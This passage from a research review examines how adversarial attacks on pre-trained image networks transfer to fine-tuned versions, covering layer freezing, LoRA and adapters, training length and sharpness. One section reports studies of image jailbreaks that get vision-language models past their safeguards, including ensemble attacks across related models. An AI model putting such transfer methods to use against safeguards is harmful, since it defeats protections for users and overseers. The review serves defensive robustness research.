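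The choice of images for those measurements could decide the outcome. Gupta and colleagues proved that two networks that compute the same function must be equally vulnerable, but matching features on clean photographs is a much weaker condition. A fine-tuned network may still respond as the original does to inputs that nobody measured, while the copy responds differently. The researchers would therefore have to match the networks on altered images too, using different attacks from the ones in the final test. Otherwise, they could attribute a difference in features to the weights.

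## How the amount and kind of fine-tuning changes attack transfer

Feature distillation is meant to give a new network the pre-trained network's features without starting from its weights. Researchers can instead start from those weights and vary how far fine-tuning moves them. If the distance version of the weight-similarity explanation is right, attacks made on the pre-trained network should work less well the further the weights move.

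Chin and colleagues found some support for the distance version when they held weights near their starting values with L2-SP, which raised attack success on four of five data sets. Developers also affect how far the weights move by choosing how long to train, how large the steps are and which weights can change.

### How far the weights travel

How far fine-tuning moves the weights depends on the number of training steps, their length and how well their directions agree. A hundred steps of length 0.01 in the same direction move the weights a distance of 1. If each step were at right angles to all the others, they would move the weights only 0.1. Real fine-tuning usually falls in between. Steps probably point in more similar directions when the network keeps making the same kinds of mistake, so an unfamiliar task should move the weights further.

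In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) pre-trained a small image network on either plant diseases or bird species, then fine-tuned it to recognise 22 kinds of plant leaf. When the network had started with plant diseases, its weights moved less during fine-tuning, and the networks before and after fine-tuning were also more similar by CKA. This fits what Neyshabur and colleagues found: fine-tuning an ImageNet network on chest X-rays moved its weights further than fine-tuning it on photographs, clip art or drawings.

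Ning and Braza ran no attacks and froze the first two blocks of layers, so their result covers only part of the question. Tasks that change the weights a lot also tend to have images unlike the pre-training data, which is another reason not to compare attack success across tasks.

### Freezing some of the layers

Freezing layers gives more control over which weights fine-tuning changes. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) attacked networks fine-tuned with all, some or none of the inherited layers frozen. Their attack, like the later one by Lei and colleagues, alters an image so that its features nearly match those of a second image, but it can match them at any chosen layer.

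Each layer (or block of layers, in a ResNet) receives only the previous one's output. If the two images have identical features at layer 10, and the transferred network has kept the first ten layers unchanged, it must put both images in the same class, whatever its later layers do. In practice the features match only approximately, because the attacker has to keep the changes to the image hard to see.

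The table gives two success rates for each network, one for making it choose the second image's class and one for causing any mistake. The transferred network had classified all the clean images correctly.

| New task | Frozen layers | Chosen class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 93% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 96% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 44% | 95% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1% | 37% |

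Attack success falls as the number of frozen layers falls, but the four networks also differ in their tasks, their numbers of classes and the amount of distortion allowed. The flower network has a different architecture from the other three, and the iris network was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance made it fail.

A comparison within the traffic-sign network is more convincing. Wang and colleagues aimed the attack at each layer of the pre-trained network, and success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. The iris network came from the same pre-trained network but had 15 frozen layers, and the attack that aimed for a chosen class worked best on it at layer 15. Later layers were therefore good targets as long as fine-tuning hadn't changed them. This is good evidence that changing a layer weakens attacks aimed at it, but it doesn't show whether the change in weights or the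 change in features is responsible.

Fine-tuning every weight doesn't necessarily weaken the attack much. Following a PyTorch tutorial, Wang and colleagues built networks that distinguish ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against networks trained by linear probing and 87.4% against fully fine-tuned ones. They suggest that fine-tuning barely changed the weights because it was short and used a low learning rate. The task was also easy to attack, since it had only two classes and ImageNet already includes both ants and bees.

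A weight distance of zero doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer, either. Wang and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner attacks that fooled the pre-trained networks on their original classes. Fewer than 0.3% of the altered images fooled the transferred networks, even though the face and iris networks had kept all their inherited weights. The smallest change that crosses a boundary between two old classes may not come close to a boundary between new ones. In the margin argument, the hybrid network would still have a positive margin, so the attack would fail before fine-tuning changed any inherited weight.

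### Pushing the features apart

Wang and colleagues also tried moving the features on purpose. They unfroze all the layers of the face and iris networks and retrained them on the new task, with the added requirement that

sum over training images of ‖u ∘ (f(x) − g(x))‖ > T.

Here f(x) and g(x) are the pre-trained and transferred networks' features at the chosen layer, and T is the minimum total difference. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and u lists the total size of each neuron's outgoing weights to the next layer. A difference therefore counts more in a neuron with larger outgoing weights.

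On faces, separating the features cut the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen class from 93% to 31%, while accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. On irises, the success rate fell to 13% and accuracy rose slightly. But attacks that only had to cause a mistake still succeeded 91% of the time on faces and 95% on irises. Imitating a particular class became much harder, but the networks did not become much more resistant to disturbance. The usual attack success rate, which counts any mistake, would have shown only a small benefit.

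Developers with little data may be unable to move the weights far from their pre-trained values without losing accuracy. When Wang and colleagues reduced the face data from 90 images per person to 50, linear probing still reached 98% accuracy, but unfreezing two more layers cut it to 19%.

### Why the location of the change matters

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much full fine-tuning changed each layer of two ResNets and a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. The early layers changed least in all three.

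Layer size partly explains the ResNet results. Later layers in a ResNet tend to have more weights, so the same average change per weight gives a greater total distance. This is less of a problem for the transformer, whose main layers are all the same size.

Ban and Dong concluded that attacks should target early layers. They made a single pattern, capped at 0.05 (about 13/255), that can be added to any image and raises the activations of the pre-trained network's first layer. They compared its success rate with that of older attacks on networks fine-tuned for ten data sets. This rate is the share of all altered test images that a network misclassifies, so it includes images the network would have got wrong anyway.

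One of the older attacks, which uses the network's predictions, made the pre-trained ResNet-101 misclassify 88% of ImageNet images, but its success rate averaged 44% against the fine-tuned versions. The first-layer attack succeeded on only 37% of images against the pre-trained network but 67% against the fine-tuned ones. An attack's strength on the pre-trained network is therefore a poor guide to its strength after fine-tuning.

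This fits the idea that attacks survive if they exploit something fine-tuning doesn't change. But the images changed along with the weights. Edges and textures occur in almost all photographs, so an attack on the layer that detects them might work better on new data sets even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Testing both attacks on linear probes trained on the same ten data sets would show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

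Ban and Dong argue that the gradients used to build the first-layer attack point in similar directions for different images, which helps the attack carry over to new data. On ResNet-101, the average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.61, compared with 0.002 for the older attack. This explanation fits the vision transformer less well. On that model, the first-layer attack and another attack had nearly equal similarities (0.14 and 0.13), but their average success rates were 94% and 53%.

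The best layer to attack also depends on the pre-training. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied three vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet in different ways. MAE, trained to fill in missing parts of images, was easiest to disturb in its early layers. DINO, trained without labels to give different views of an image similar features, was easiest to disturb in its middle layers, and AugReg, trained on labelled images, in its deepest layers. A layer that hardly changes during fine-tuning is therefore useful to an attacker only if small changes to the image can disturb it.

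### Low-rank updates and adapters

Zheng and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with two methods that freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small number of new ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds an update to some of the network's weight matrices, each the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, an update made from a 768-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-768 matrix has only 12,288 trainable numbers. AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules alongside existing layers.

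They fine-tuned the three transformers on ten data sets with each method and attacked them with a cap of 10/255. These are the average shares of altered test images that the networks misclassified:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' attack | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| An older attack on features | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Ban and Dong's attack | 51% | 63% | 67% |

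All three attacks worked best, on average, when the pre-trained weights stayed frozen. The gap between frozen and updated weights is small for the strongest attack partly because it had little room to grow, since a network that gives the same answer for every image is already wrong 90% of the time on a data set with ten equally common classes.

Individual data sets show much larger differences. DINO networks adapted to read house numbers misclassified 37% of the images altered by Zheng and colleagues' attack after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. With Ban and Dong's attack, the figures were 5%, 87% and 85%. House numbers look very different from most ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning probably had to change the network a lot. On STL10, whose images resemble ImageNet's, Zheng and colleagues' attack caused errors on 88% to 89% of images with all three methods.

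The distance version predicts this pattern, but it doesn't hold for every network. Against MAE, Ban and Dong's attack averaged about 95% with all three fine-tuning methods. Against AugReg, Zheng and colleagues' attack did slightly better after full fine-tuning than after either of the other two methods, which take less compute.

The comparison also varies more than distance. LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but its thin matrices can contain large numbers, so an update with few trainable weights may still move the network's weights far. AdaptFormer doesn't change the inherited weights, so the distance between them is exactly zero, but its added modules change the features. Ban and Dong's attack caused errors on only 57% of images, on average, for DINO networks tuned with AdaptFormer, and on 16% for STL10. Measuring feature distance might detect changes from the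 adapters that weight distance would miss.

Another test used an adversarially pre-trained transformer. Attack success rates were below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. Attacks succeeded nearly ten percentage points more often on the LoRA version, even though both versions had similar accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain why freezing the weights helped the attacks. The result also agrees with Arakelyan and colleagues' comparison of 352 networks, in which attacks worked less well when developers had trained every layer.

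### Longer training does not always weaken attacks

In one of Ban and Dong's experiments, attacks became more effective as fine-tuning continued. After five passes through STL10's training images, a fine-tuned network classified 95.4% of clean test images and 55.0% of altered ones correctly. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy had risen to 97.0% on clean images but fallen to 29.0% on altered ones. If training keeps moving the weights away from their starting values, the weight-similarity explanation predicts that attacks should become less effective.

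These figures correspond to an attack success rate of about 42% after the fifth pass and 70% after the nineteenth, assuming the attack never corrected one of the network's mistakes. The small gain in clean accuracy can't account for that increase. Either the weights had moved back towards their pre-trained values, which seems unlikely, or the attack became more effective as the weights moved further from them. The attack targets the first layer, which fine-tuning barely changes, so the later layers may have come to depend more on the activations that the attack disturbs. The network might also have become easier to fool in general.

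This is only one network on one data set, and it resisted the attack best after five passes. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that more fine-tuning always gives more protection.

The kind of fine-tuning can matter more than the amount. Ban and Dong fine-tuned the same pre-trained ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, the average error rate was 78% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 30% after adversarial fine-tuning. The attack probably didn't cause all the errors in that 30%, since even the weakest of the eleven attacks they tried gave an error rate of 22%.

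Adversarial pre-training alone helped much less. When Ban and Dong adversarially pre-trained a network but fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, the same attack method still caused errors on 69% of images, compared with 32% when they used adversarial training at both stages. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently undo much of a pre-trained network's resistance.

### Vision-language models with the same starting weights

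Some closely related models share far less vulnerability than these image classifiers do. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models that answer questions about images. They searched for images that would get past a model's safeguards, and used another language model to score how harmful and useful the answers were. The images worked on every model the researchers attacked directly but hardly ever on other models, even those that shared an image-processing component or a language model with the ones attacked.

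Four of the models started from the same weights, with the same image component, the same language model and the same randomly initialised connector, which passes information from the image component to the language model. One was trained on a single data set, and the other three on that data set plus additional data. An image made on the first model raised that model's score to about 87.5%. It raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, so roughly a third to three fifths of the effect carried over.

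Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tested the attack image on later versions of the same model. The attack weakened gradually as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack and 87.5% on the version they had attacked, so about a sixth of the effect remained.

This test isolates the effect of training time, because the model's starting weights, design and data all stayed the same. The result is in the direction the distance version predicts, and it shows that moderate further training can remove most of an attack's effect. But Schaeffer and colleagues did not report weight distances with these results, so it is unclear how far the weights had moved. They describe the models as "highly similar" and acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term.

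Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the total distance. They compared two models with the same components and starting weights. In the first, the connector and language model trained together throughout. In the second, the connector trained alone first, so the language model began training with a different connector in place. Attacks on the first model didn't transfer to the second at all.

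The connector contains only a small share of the model's weights, but all the image information the language model receives passes through it. A modest change there might therefore disrupt an attack more than a larger change spread across the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the connector is important, though they didn't swap connectors between models to check. Their suggestion fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on features transfer only if the two models' features are aligned.

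*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that image attacks on a public vision-language model often fail after full fine-tuning, although the paper's purpose-built attack still succeeded.

### Attacks fitted too closely to one network

These attacks may have failed because they exploited details specific to the source model rather than weaknesses it shares with related models. The failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the models share few weaknesses.

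The margin argument shows how this could happen. Suppose one altered image has a margin of −4 on the source network, and that margin can change by up to 2 per unit of weight distance. Another image has a margin of −3, which can change by up to 0.5 per unit. An attacker who looks only at the source network will prefer the first image, because it fools that network more decisively. But the first image is guaranteed to fool a fine-tuned network only up to a weight distance of 2, and the second up to a distance of 6. Searching longer on the source could therefore produce an attack that transfers less well.

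Schaeffer and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They attacked eight of nine closely related models at once and tested the attack on the one left out. The attacks almost reached the maximum score, except when the target was the model whose connector had first been trained alone. Attacks on only one or two related models transferred less well. Most of these models evidently shared weaknesses that an attack on a single model tended to miss.

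They suggest that images give an attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 256 possible values for each colour. They estimate at most about 10^100 possibilities for the text attacks they used as a comparison, which had transferred between language models. Finding an image that worked on eight models also took about as many steps as finding one that worked on a single model, which suggests that there were many suitable images to find.

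The freedom to choose among many altered images can't alone explain the poor transfer. A photograph with 224 by 224 pixels still has about 10^185,000 altered versions under a cap of 8/255, and attacks on image classifiers can transfer under that cap. The attack's goal may also matter. An attack on a classifier only has to make it choose a wrong class, whereas these attacks had to make a model produce a whole harmful answer, which could require a more exact match between the models.

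Experiments on image classifiers show that the source network's training affects transfer even when the source and target have no common origin. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and used the version saved after each pass to attack nine fully trained networks. The learning rate fell tenfold after 50 passes and again after 100. For all nine targets, attacks transferred best from the source after 51 to 55 passes and became less successful as it continued to train.

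When Gubri and colleagues lowered the learning rate at a different point in training, the peak in transfer usually moved with the drop. The exception was a drop after 25 epochs, when the network was still learning quickly. When they never lowered the learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. The learning rate therefore appears to have caused the peak, though the effect may be specific to how the source network trained.

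They connected the peak to sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance D in the steepest direction raises the loss by about

½ × h × D²,

where h is the sharpness in that direction. If D is 0.1, the loss rises by 2 when h is 400 but by only 0.5 when h is 100. The same weight distance can therefore have a much larger effect on one network than on another. Fine-tuning may not move the weights in the steepest direction, and h describes the loss on clean images, so it can't directly predict whether an attack will survive.

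Whenever the learning rate dropped, sharpness fell abruptly and attack transfer rose. Sharpness then increased slowly as transfer declined. This is only a correlation, but Gubri and colleagues also trained source networks to have low sharpness over an unusually large region around their weights. Attacks made on these networks succeeded up to 47 percentage points more often than attacks made on ordinary networks whose training was stopped at the best point for transfer. Training for low sharpness could also have changed other properties of the source networks, but the result makes it more likely that sharpness affects transfer.

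They also tested whether early versions of a network are better sources because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. If so, a network trained on data containing mostly non-robust features should become a better source as training continues. Using the modified data sets from Ilyas and colleagues, they found that attack transfer peaked and then declined in a similar way whether the data contained mostly robust or mostly non-robust features.

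None of the targets in these experiments was fine-tuned from the source, so movement away from shared starting weights cannot explain the decline in transfer. A publisher's choice of training schedule for a pre-trained network could similarly affect how well attacks on it transfer to networks fine-tuned from it, even if the fine-tuning stays the same.

Versions of a single model saved early and late in training could help separate the two effects. Weight distance is the same in both directions, so if it alone determined transfer, attacks made on the early version should fool the late one about as often as the reverse. If longer training makes attacks fit their source too closely, attacks made on the early version should transfer better. Researchers would also have to attack each version directly, in case one was easier to fool.
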